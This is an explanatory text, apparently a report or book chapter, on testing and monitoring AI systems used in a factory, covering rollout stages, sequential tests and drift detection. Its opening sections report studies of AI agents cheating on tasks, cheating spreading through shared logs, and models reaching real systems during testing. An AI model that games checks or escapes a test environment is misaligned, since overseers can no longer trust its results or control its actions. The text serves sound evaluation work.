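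Cheating rates also depend on the task and the instructions. MIRI's review cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one test. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, and the lowest cheating rate was 0%. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that all but one cheated. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate alone would overstate their ability.

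Kouremetis then tried stricter instructions, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Those four increases may be chance, because the study's 1,518 runs work out at one per combination of model, task and instructions, too few to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. The overall fall is much less likely to be chance. A factory should therefore test the agent with the exact instructions it will use, and test it again if someone rewrites them.

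Seeing other agents cheat can also lead an agent to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, and 34% of the time after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

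If the factory's agent reads a log of other agents' actions, testing it with an empty log may greatly understate the problem. Testers should also use logs that record a past cheat. After a real incident, staff should delete the record of the cheat from anything that agents read, since marking it as rejected offers little protection.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the claim that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse trouble when more is at stake. Vaid's results make it plausible that cheating carries over between tasks, but those tasks did not differ in how much harm cheating could do. An agent might cheat less when the stakes are high, or a high-stakes task might offer fewer shortcuts. Gray Swan's average is not enough to determine whether the claim holds in a particular workplace.

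Automated checks miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read the full record of each run and flag violations. UK AISI checked this monitor against cases that people had found by hand, but still treats the monitor's rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm each successful cheat that its software found, which removes false alarms but can't recover the cases that the software missed. A factory that relies on an automated grader should have someone read a random sample of the runs that the grader cleared.

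I would use the tracker to rule out models with very high rates, then measure the remaining ones on the factory's own jobs. Engineers could build 25 scenarios from past requests, each with a shortcut that a careless worker might take, and run each one 20 times. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 500 runs give about as much information as 75 independent ones. Adding new scenarios would help more than running the same 25 again.

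### Isolated copies, limited permissions and reversible actions

The most realistic test of an agent uses the live ordering system, real suppliers and real staff, all of which the agent could harm. Testing in a safe copy protects them but leaves out much of what causes failures, and the agent may recognise that it is in a copy. Engineers have three main ways to balance realism against safety.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What the test leaves out | How the protection can fail |
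|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy of the systems | Everything outside the copy | Real replies from suppliers and staff | A wrong setting connects the copy to the real network |
| Live systems, limited permissions | Anything the agent's account can't reach | Jobs that need wider access | The agent does harm through actions it is allowed to take |
| Live systems, reversible actions | Records and orders that staff can restore | Jobs whose effects nobody can undo | Nobody notices the mistake in time |

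An isolated copy of the live system suits the tests most likely to go badly, such as impossible tasks and requests from someone pretending to be a manager. Engineers can reset the copy and run it thousands of times, but they have to check that it is isolated. Anthropic's models reached real companies because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic first reviewed more than 141,000 runs, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger later search. All the cases found in that search came from evaluations built by the same partner.

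As a simple check before each test, a script inside the copy could try to contact an outside address. If it gets an answer, the test doesn't start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further layer, software that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent evaluations and found several wrong settings that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the test. By October it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

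Limited permissions let the agent work with real data and people. Its account might let it read the camera's log and draft orders but not change the threshold. The ordering system has to enforce these limits, because written instructions can leave gaps, as they did in Philadelphia. Testers should count every blocked attempt, because an agent that tries 50 times to change the threshold has failed even if every attempt is blocked. A good result supports giving the agent only the permissions it had during the test.

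The agent can do more of the real job when its actions can be reversed. The factory might hold every outgoing email for an hour and send orders to suppliers only at the end of the day. Suppose the agent does 100 jobs a day and makes a harmful mistake in 1% of them. If staff catch 90% of the mistakes in time, one gets through every ten days on average. The 90% is a guess until testers plant bad orders and count how many the staff stop. Staff can't reverse some actions at all, such as telling a supplier a confidential price.

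These arrangements work best together. The factory could look for common failures in an isolated copy of the live system. It could also run the agent in shadow mode, recording its proposed actions without carrying them out, though suppliers won't reply to actions that are only proposed. After these tests, it could give the agent narrow permissions on the live system and delay everything it sends out.

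Even a long live trial can't rule out rare, expensive mistakes. By the rule of three, showing that the agent places a ruinous order less than once in 10,000 jobs would take 30,000 jobs without one, or 300 days at 100 jobs a day. The factory can instead set a spending limit of $200 a day in the ordering system, so that the agent can't lose more than that through orders in a day, however it behaves. The limit is also much easier to test than the agent, because ordinary software does the same thing each time under the same conditions. An engineer can learn a good deal from one attempt to spend $201.

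## Trying the system on the live line in stages

A spending limit and a delay on outgoing emails restrict the harm an agent's mistakes can do, so it can do real work before anyone fully trusts it. A factory can introduce any system this way, giving it more control only as the evidence improves. The inspection camera would begin in shadow mode, running on live parts while nobody acts on its output. It would then advise an inspector who still checks every part, take control of one line or one shift, and finally go into full use.

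Software companies release new versions in a similar way. The engineers' reason is the title of an interview study cited in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026): "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes stages for every change, including new hardware and new models.

### Shadow mode

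*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at a children's hospital in Toronto found a serious fault in a model by running it in shadow mode, which doctors call a silent trial. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection but 0.50 on new patients, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney. The doctors treating the children never saw these predictions, so nobody's care depended on them.

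The new patients were younger, and their right kidney was more often the affected one, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They had used these patients to find the fault, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on other patients, where it scored above 0.9. A factory could have the same problem if the lab stored full-quality photographs and the computer on the line compressed them.

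Shadow mode also finds problems that depend on timing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI systems that control robots. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and shadow mode found the other 40%. Faults in how the system retried failed actions appeared only in shadow mode.

The factory still needs to know which parts are really defective. If it compares the camera only with its inspectors, a defect that both miss will count as a correct pass. The factory should include known defective parts in the trial and check a sample of the rest with a trusted method. Hospitals often neglect this kind of check. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that nearly all of its 75 studies reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against true answers established on site.

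Shadow mode can't show how people will react, because nobody turns a part to avoid a false reject that has no consequences. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that shadow mode can't directly establish whether a system reduces workload or changes decisions. The camera can move to the next stage when it meets both error limits on parts with known answers, delivers each result before the part leaves the station, and shows no unexplained difference from its lab results.

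### Advice, then limited control

In the next stage, an inspector sees the camera's verdict but still examines every part and makes the decision. The factory can now measure how often inspectors overrule the camera when it is wrong, and whether the extra screen slows them down. The breast-screening study suggests that people may check less carefully once a machine has given an answer, so this arrangement is less safe than it seems.

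Good results at this stage may also depend on the inspector catching defects that the camera passes, which will stop happening once inspectors look only at flagged parts. Before giving the camera control, the factory should recalculate the pair's miss rate, counting every defective part the camera passed as if it had reached a customer. If the rate is still 2% or less, the camera can take over one shift.

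Suppose that shift makes half of each day's output, including 50 defective parts. If the camera misses 5% of them, a ten-day trial will let through about 25 defective parts, half as many as a trial on the whole output. The factory can hold the parts until it has checked a sample. During limited control, it can also learn how loaders respond to real rejections, whether rejected parts pile up, and how staff cope when the camera stops.

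The other shift keeps its manual inspection so that the two can be compared over the same days. Comparing this month's camera with last month's inspectors would be less reliable, because a new batch of material could explain the difference. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) similarly warns that when a model is released, the data can shift during the comparison itself. Day and night shifts also differ in their lamps and staff, so the factory should swap the two arrangements between shifts halfway through.

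A trial on one shift can't show what happens when the whole factory depends on the camera. If the camera fails during the trial, inspectors from the other shift can help, but after full release they may have other jobs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, recommends full deployment only after engineers have tested both the monitoring and the return to the old system. An older model may also need the image-cropping software and threshold it was used with, so engineers should save and restore all three together.

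Full use covers every shift and lasts long enough to reveal rare failures, but it removes the comparison with manual inspection. The factory could manually inspect one shift a month to preserve some of that comparison and give inspectors practice.

### Why daily significance tests mislead

Managers will want to look at the results of a live trial as they arrive each day. Suppose a manager compares the camera's miss rate with the inspectors' every morning, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, and ends the trial as soon as the difference is significant. If the two are equally good, a single test on a date fixed in advance would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. Testing every morning raises that error rate because each extra test is another opportunity for a false result.

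*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates the effect for equally spaced looks at accumulating data:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Twenty tests on separate data would give a 64% chance of a false finding. The increase is smaller here because each look includes all the earlier data, but a month of daily checks still raises the error rate to five times its intended level. With unlimited looks, a false finding is certain eventually. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) gives an example from a commercial platform for testing websites, where the dashboard at one point showed a significant difference between two identical versions of a page.

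### A sequential test of 2% against 5%

A sequential test sets its limits so that people can check the results after every part. The best-known version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible miss rates by calculating how much more likely the results so far would be under one than under the other.

Suppose the factory wants to know whether the camera misses 2% of defective parts, which is acceptable, or 5%, which would send it back to the lab. After each defective part, the engineers update the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

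$$\text{miss: } \ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} \approx +0.916 \qquad \text{catch: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.98} \approx -0.031$$

The factory accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a camera whose rate is 2%, and a 10% risk of accepting one whose rate is 5%. Wald's approximate limits are then

$$\ln\frac{1-0.10}{0.05} \approx 2.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.10}{1-0.05} \approx -2.25$$

The test continues until the total reaches 2.89, which supports a miss rate of 5%, or falls to −2.25, which supports 2%. Seventy-three catches in a row bring the total to about −2.27, so the test ends in favour of 2%. A single miss cancels about 30 catches, so a camera with one early miss would need 103 defective parts to reach the same limit. Four misses among the first 28 defective parts bring the total to $4 \times 0.916 - 24 \times 0.031 \approx 2.92$, and the test ends in favour of 5%.

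Checking the results repeatedly doesn't inflate the error rate because the limit applies to the whole sequence of results. Any sequence that reaches 2.89 is at least $e^{2.89} \approx 18$ times as likely from a 5% camera as from a 2% camera. The total probability of such sequences is at most 1 for the 5% camera, so it is at most 1/18, or 5.6%, for the 2% camera, however often anyone checks. This bound is slightly above the intended 5% because Wald's limits are approximate.

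The test also tends to end sooner than a fixed-size test with the same two error rates, which would need about 300 defective parts. By Wald's approximation, this test needs roughly 165 on average if the true rate is 2%, and about 105 if it is 1%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports similar savings in comparisons of robot controllers. Two versions of a towel-folding controller, run 50 times each, succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. Three sequential methods would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 runs of each version. When two other controllers succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 runs, none of the methods reached a decision, which was appropriate because the data were not enough to separate them.

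### What the verdict for 2% leaves open

The test only compares a miss rate of 2% with one of 5%, and the true rate may be neither, so 73 catches in a row don't prove that it is below 2%. If the true rate were 3%, the test would still choose 2% roughly 70% of the time. Even with a 4% miss rate, the camera has about a 5% chance of catching 73 defective parts in a row.

To show that a camera's miss rate is below 2%, the factory needs either the fixed-size test described earlier or a sequential test that treats 2% as unacceptable. If the sequential test compares 1% with 2%, with a 5% risk of accepting a camera that misses 2% and a 10% risk of rejecting one that misses 1%, it can accept a camera only after at least 285 catches in a row. The test of 2% against 5% is more useful for deciding whether a camera is good enough for the next limited trial.

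The calculation also assumes that results are independent. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard for this kind of testing, makes the same assumption about defects. Four misses among 28 parts from one damaged batch may reflect a problem with that batch more than the camera's usual miss rate.

Wald's test also requires the factory to choose its stopping rule beforehand. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes newer methods that remain valid if someone stops testing for an unplanned reason, such as a broken conveyor. Snyder and colleagues found that one such method was less likely to detect small differences within a fixed number of trials, so a factory that knows its maximum sample size may prefer a test designed for that size.

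### Five hours on an electric-motor line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a production trial of learned robot controllers at an electric motor factory in Pohang, South Korea. A two-armed robot inserted and soldered three cables into each motor. The cables bend, and the gap around each cable tip is only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, so people had previously done the job by hand. The robot used learned controllers for gripping, insertion and soldering, and fixed movements for the rest.

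The system made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, excluding three stoppages. A jam in the solder feeder caused one stoppage. The other two happened because the operator forgot to load cables, and the robot could not detect that they were missing.

The robot was almost as fast as experienced workers once its interruptions and their breaks were counted. It took 159 seconds per motor when nobody was nearby, compared with 141 seconds for the workers. It had no fence around it, and it slowed to 70% of its normal speed when a person came close and stopped if they entered its working area. Kim and colleagues estimated from recordings of ten motors that these interruptions added 9% to production time. The full run took 5 hours and 10 minutes, or 172 seconds per motor, which is consistent with that estimate. Workers in Korea take a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of work, which raises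 their average from 141 to about 169 seconds.

The reported quality-control pass rate of 99.4% is per soldered connection (322 of 324 passed). Both failures involved a black cable, and each motor has only one, so two different motors needed repair. The pass rate per motor was therefore 106 of 108, or 98.1%. With so few motors, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per motor is about 5.7%. If the factory had used the sequential test of 2% against 5%, two failures and 106 passes would have put the total at −1.46. This is between the two limits, so the test would still have been running, unless the first 73 motors were all good or the second failure came after the 103rd motor.

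In both failures, the cable snapped into its hole and vibrated. It was fully inserted for a moment, so the software ended the task, and then the cable slipped partly out. The engineers later added a half-second recheck and a monitor for eight kinds of fault. In later tests, the monitor detected 78% of soldering failures and at least 96.7% of each other kind. Neither addition was active during the factory run, so the results from the 108 motors don't measure how well the improved system works.

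The trial showed that learned controllers can do this job for several hours at close to human speed. It also revealed practical problems, such as forgotten cables, that a test of the controllers alone would have missed. But all the researchers work for Neuromeka, which owns the factory, and they had spent a year developing the system and fitting it to the site. Another factory would have different parts and less experienced support. The five-hour trial was also too short to include the humidity changes that disrupted the denim-sewing robot, or to estimate how often the safety monitor would fail to detect a person. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

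### Choosing the trial period

The line makes 100 defective parts a day, so the sequential test could favour 2% before the first day ends, using parts from only one crew and perhaps one batch. The factory therefore needs a minimum trial period as well as a statistical limit.

Engineers can start by listing what changes and how often. A trial of a few weeks can include every shift, several handovers, the weekly lens cleaning and deliveries from each supplier. If maintenance happens once a quarter, the factory can schedule the trial to span it and compare results from before and after. Unplanned events require a longer trial. If a tool breaks at random about once every 20 working days, the trial must last about 60 working days for a 95% chance of including at least one break, and that may be the only example engineers get.

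People and procedures may also need longer to settle than the one week set apart in the user trial. *Validation is not enough*, a study of AI systems in hospitals, treats the first six months after deployment separately and repeats the analysis using three and nine months instead.

Covering all the seasons takes a year, which delays any benefit from the system. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within 12 months. Researchers ran it in shadow mode from September 2022 to August 2023, and 22 of the 100 people used homelessness services. The model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing system missed. The trial provided good evidence that the predictions were useful, but those 17 people did not get that help.

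The cost of waiting is easier to calculate for the camera. At a miss rate of 1% and a false reject rate of 5%, its errors cost $1,490 a day, which is $510 below the point where manual inspection becomes cheaper. Another 200 working days in shadow mode would cost about $100,000 in lost savings. If winter condensation raised the miss rate to 5%, the four extra misses a day would cost $2,000, or $120,000 over 60 winter working days if nobody noticed. Assuming a one-in-five chance of this happening, the expected loss is $24,000, so waiting for winter would cost more than it saves.

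That conclusion would not hold if a missed defect could injure someone. Otherwise, the factory can release the camera for the seasons it has tested and have an inspector check every part again during the first two weeks of cold weather. This would cost about $5,000 in lost savings. If condensation raised the miss rate to 5%, the camera would miss about 50 defective parts in those two weeks instead of the usual ten.

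## Monitoring performance when true answers are scarce

Once the camera is in full use, the factory learns very little about the camera's mistakes. Inspectors recheck the parts it flags, but about 9,400 others go to customers each day, and a missed crack may be found months later or never. The factory has plenty of photographs and verdicts from the camera, but it can't calculate the miss rate without knowing which parts are actually cracked.

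In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined how organisations monitor AI systems in use. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted passages from the papers in the same way. The camera examples in this table are illustrations.

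| Category | Question | Example for the inspection camera |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Miss rate and false reject rate |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Share of verdicts that arrive before the part leaves the station |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | Share of flagged parts that inspectors clear |
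| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Unexplained changes to the threshold |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Completeness of the inspection records that a contract requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on jobs and skills |

Participants and papers repeatedly described a lack of trusted guidelines and standards. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another wanted to know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Obstacles to monitoring functionality included missing true answers and the difficulty of detecting gradual decline. Rao and colleagues collected opinions rather than measuring how often monitoring fails, and they focused on generative AI such as chatbots. However, the shortage of true answers is at least as bad for a camera system when the items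 it misjudges leave the building.

### Comparing new photographs with old ones

A drift detector is software that raises an alarm when recent inputs differ from earlier ones. It needs no true answers. Most drift detectors use a two-sample test, which works like this:

1. Engineers save a reference sample, such as 200 photographs from the period when they validated the camera.
2. The detector collects a recent sample, such as 200 photographs from today.
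3. It reduces each photograph to one or more numbers, such as average brightness.
4. It calculates a distance between the two sets of numbers.
5. It raises an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would usually produce between two samples from the same source.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\big|$$

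Here $F(x)$ is the share of a sample with brightness $x$ or less. With 200 photographs in each sample and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the limit for $D$ is about 0.136. If 40% of the reference photographs and 60% of today's are darker than some level, $D$ is at least 0.20, so the detector raises an alarm.

With 10,000 photographs in each sample, the limit falls to about 0.019, so a difference of two percentage points is enough to set off an alarm. A busy line will therefore set off many alarms over harmless changes. Some changes even lower the miss rate. In the first section's example, the camera missed 0.5% of matt defective parts and 3% of glossy ones. If the factory stopped making glossy parts, the photographs would change a great deal, but the miss rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

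The detector can also raise no alarm when the camera starts making errors. A concept shift, such as a tighter tolerance for scratches, can leave the photographs unchanged, and then comparing them cannot reveal the shift, however many the factory collects.

Detectors can raise alarms when nothing has changed at all. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five of them for 30 simulated days on a standard dataset about adults' incomes, drawing each day's cases from the reference data. One was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into $B$ bins and compares the share in each bin before ($p_b$) and after ($q_b$):

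$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}(q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

Singh used ten bins and the industry's usual alarm limit of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days, and with 250, on 0.4. Chance variation within the bins causes these alarms. When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, PSI averages roughly $(B-1)/n$ for $B$ bins and a batch of $n$ cases. With ten bins, this average is 0.18 for 50 cases, already close to the limit, and 0.045 for 200.

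A detector with few false alarms may be insensitive. One called maximum mean discrepancy almost never raised a false alarm in Singh's test, but it also missed almost all the real changes. The KS test did best, raising an alarm on up to 90% of the days with a large shift in people's ages. Singh also reports that stricter limits cut false alarms sharply, although the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without them. The results come from one dataset, so a factory would have to tune its detector on its own photographs from weeks when it knows nothing important changed.

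### Estimating errors without new labels

Some methods try to estimate how many mistakes the camera makes, which a drift detector doesn't do. They combine the lab's labelled photographs with unlabelled ones from the line.

**Importance weighting** extends the earlier reweighting by lighting condition to individual photographs. Each labelled photograph $x_i$ gets a weight equal to how much more common that kind of photograph is on the line than in the lab:

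$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{lab}}(x)}$$

As before, $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The formula is correct if the change is a pure input shift, meaning that each photograph still has the same right answer, and if every kind of photograph on the line also occurs in the lab. If the lab never photographed a product, $p_{\text{lab}}(x) = 0$ for photographs of that product, and no weight can correct for their absence from the lab data.

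For a pure prevalence shift, the weights depend on the true class instead, $w(y) = p_{\text{new}}(y)/p_{\text{lab}}(y)$. The factory doesn't know the new share of defective parts, but it can work it out from the share of parts that the camera flags, $q$, if the miss rate $m$ and the false reject rate $r$ have stayed the same:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{defective}) = \frac{q - r}{1 - m - r}$$

On a normal day the camera flags 594 of 10,000 parts, so the estimated defect rate is $(5.94\% - 5\%)/94\% = 1\%$. If it flags 782, the estimate rises to 3%. The formula assumes that the camera's error rates haven't changed, but a dirty lens that raised the false reject rate from 5% to 6.9% would also produce about 782 flags, with no more defective parts than before.

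**Average confidence** is simpler still. If the model gives probability $f_k(x)$ to answer $k$, the estimated accuracy over $N$ new photographs is the average probability of the answer it chose:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_k f_k(x_j)$$

A model that is 90% sure of half the photographs and 98% sure of the rest would have an estimated accuracy of 94%. This estimate works if the model is calibrated on the new photographs, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. Most of Jourdan and colleagues' gas-sensor models lost this calibration as their accuracy fell, which is when the factory would need the estimate.

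Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a way to estimate a model's error rate on new photographs without assuming that its confidence figures are accurate. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled photographs below it equals the model's known error rate. The share of new photographs below the same threshold is the estimated new error rate. For example, if the model got 40 of 1,000 labelled photographs wrong, the threshold would be set so that 40 of them fell below it. If 90 of 1,000 new photographs then fell below it, the estimated error rate would be 9%. Across many image and text collections, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

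For the inspection camera, however, overall accuracy is the wrong quantity to monitor because it barely changes when the camera misses more defects. At a miss rate of 1%, the camera makes 496 mistakes a day, 495 of them false rejects. At a miss rate of 10%, it makes 505. Engineers would have to estimate accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point to detect the difference. They could instead calculate the expected number of misses by adding up the model's defect probabilities for all the parts it passed. But only about one passed part in 9,400 is defective when the camera works normally, so checking that such small probabilities are calibrated would take tens of thousands of true answers.

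### Two worlds with the same photographs

Better software can't remove the need for assumptions. The proof takes two imaginary worlds.

In both worlds, the line makes the same parts today, and the camera takes the same photographs and passes the same 9,406 parts. In world A, the customer's requirements are unchanged. The camera passes one of the 100 defective parts, so the miss rate is 1%. In world B, the customer has decided that short scratches count as defects, which makes another 100 of the passed parts defective. The camera therefore passes 101 of 200 defective parts, and the miss rate is 50.5%.

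A label-free method uses only the lab's old labelled data, the model and today's photographs. These are identical in the two worlds, so the method must return the same estimate in both. The true rates are 49.5 points apart, so the estimate is wrong by at least 24.75 points in at least one of them. A method that uses random numbers does no better on average, because it returns the same distribution of estimates in both worlds.

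Garg and colleagues state that the labelled data and the new inputs determine the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if they also determine the right answers for the new inputs. If a method could measure any model's accuracy without labels for the new inputs, an engineer could change the model's answer for one kind of photograph, see whether the accuracy rose or fell, and so work out the right answer. Measuring accuracy for every possible model is therefore as hard as building the best possible model.

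The difficulty remains even if the factory knows that concept shift is not involved. Suppose a simple camera flags every part with a visible mark. In the lab, 100 of 1,000 parts had a mark and 80 of those were defective, while 20 of the 900 unmarked parts were defective. On the line, the share of marked parts then doubles to 20%. The photographs fit an input shift and a prevalence shift equally well, but the two imply different error rates. If it is an input shift, 20 in every 900 unmarked parts are still defective, and the camera misses about 18 defective parts per 1,000 parts. If it is a prevalence shift, a fifth of defective parts still have no mark, but about 23% of all parts must now be defective, so the camera misses about 46 per 1,000.

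Asking for a set of possible answers instead of a single estimate doesn't avoid the problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers models that may return a set such as "good or defective", which must include the true answer with a stated probability within each class. The paper proves that when inputs and right answers may both change, new inputs alone can't support a guarantee that is both valid and useful. This is because sets large enough to be valid in one situation are needlessly large in another where the inputs look the same.

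### Assumptions that narrow the problem

Recent methods accept this limit and look for assumptions that are weaker or easier to check. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, assume that conditions change gradually. Their method matches this week's photographs with the most similar ones from last week, matches those with the week before, and continues back to the lab. It then carries the lab's labels forward along the chain. They prove that the error of the resulting estimate after $t$ weeks is at most

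$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is how far the photographs moved in week $i$ and $L_i$ limits how much the right answers can differ between similar photographs in consecutive weeks. The bound grows as time passes. If each week adds 0.1 percentage points, it reaches 2.6 points after half a year, more than the whole 2% allowance for misses.

In tests on gradually distorted images and on yearbook portraits from several decades, the method was more accurate than existing label-free estimates. It suits gradual changes, such as a lamp aging. But it assumes that identical photographs have the same right answer from one week to the next. It therefore does not cover a customer setting a new tolerance, which can change the right answer for the same photograph.

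*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) improves a method that calculates a pessimistic limit on the error rate instead of a best guess. Engineers train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the camera on the lab's photographs and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. The critic's answers on the new photographs stand in for the true answers in the worst plausible case. Suppose the camera's error rate in the lab is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 0.5% of lab photographs and 6% of new ones. The estimated limit on the new error rate is then $5\% + 6\% - 0.5\% = 10.5\%$, plus an allowance for sampling error.

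The original method was needlessly pessimistic because the lab's photographs and the new ones overlap, so the critic was trained to both agree and disagree on the same kinds of photograph. Mishra and Liu discount disagreement in the overlap, which gave tighter limits that still held reliably in their tests. Their practical limit assumes that the same rule determines the right answers in both places, so it too fails after a concept shift.

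*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) deals with a different ambiguity, which is whether the world has changed or the software that records it has broken. Its example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault fills in zeros for people who are listening as much as ever.

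They simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Importance weighting was off by only 0.01 when behaviour had changed but by 0.16 when the database had failed, which was worse than assuming no change (0.09). After the failure, the weighting treated the zeros as real and gave extra weight to subscribers who had truly stopped listening. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 when the database had failed. When both changes occurred together, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

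Leest and colleagues instead use records from the data pipeline, such as whether each database lookup succeeded, to find out what broke. They reproduce the fault on old data with known answers, then reweight those data using only the information that the fault did not affect. On the subscriber data with missing values, their method's average error in the estimated F1 score was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. Their method was usually the most accurate across 12 public benchmark tasks and three other prediction problems, but on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1.

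The faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the method had exact information about them. A 12-week illustration shows how the approach can still go wrong. In week 6 a failed lookup affected many subscribers, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not reflect the drop. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

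An inspection line has the same two sources of change. Photographs may become darker because the supplier's metal is duller or because new camera software uses a shorter exposure. If the factory logs exposure times and software versions, engineers can rerun the lab's labelled photographs at the new exposure and count the misses. This takes little effort and lets them account for the exposure change before estimating the effect of the metal.

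### True answers for a random few

The remaining option is to obtain some true answers, but the number required can be discouragingly large. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that act only when they are sufficiently confident, a design called selective prediction. In one experiment, they took software that sorts users' requests by purpose and turned 2.5% of its confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. A monitor received true answers for 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. Its detection rate within 2,000 probes was only 11.3%.

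Such a shift is hard to detect. Among 100 labelled cases, a 2.5% shift adds only two or three errors, which are easy to mistake for chance. The monitor also needs a strict threshold for raising an alarm, because it makes 80 checks. Splitting a 5% risk of a false alarm equally among them would leave about 0.06% for each.

In the same experiment, how well accuracy could be restored depended heavily on the type of shift. When irrelevant requests rose to 30% of the traffic, only 75.3% of the answers the system acted on were right. Reweighting with the known proportions restored this to 93.5%, although the system then acted on fewer than half of the requests. When the requests stayed the same but the right answers changed, reweighting could not help. Fresh labels could correct for a 5% shift but not a 10% shift, and even at 5% the system acted on only about half of the requests.

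The factory already gets some true answers without extra work, because it inspects flagged parts. As noted earlier for retraining, these answers are selective, since the camera's output determines which parts are inspected. Valdrighi and colleagues give other examples: a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge grants release, and a clinic gets a diagnosis only for patients it tests.

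When labels are selective, because inspectors check only the parts the camera flags, a failing camera can make quality appear to improve. If the camera's miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, the inspectors confirm about 90 defective parts a day instead of 99, and a manager might conclude that the factory is making fewer defective parts. The fall is also about the size of ordinary day-to-day variation, so nobody may notice it.

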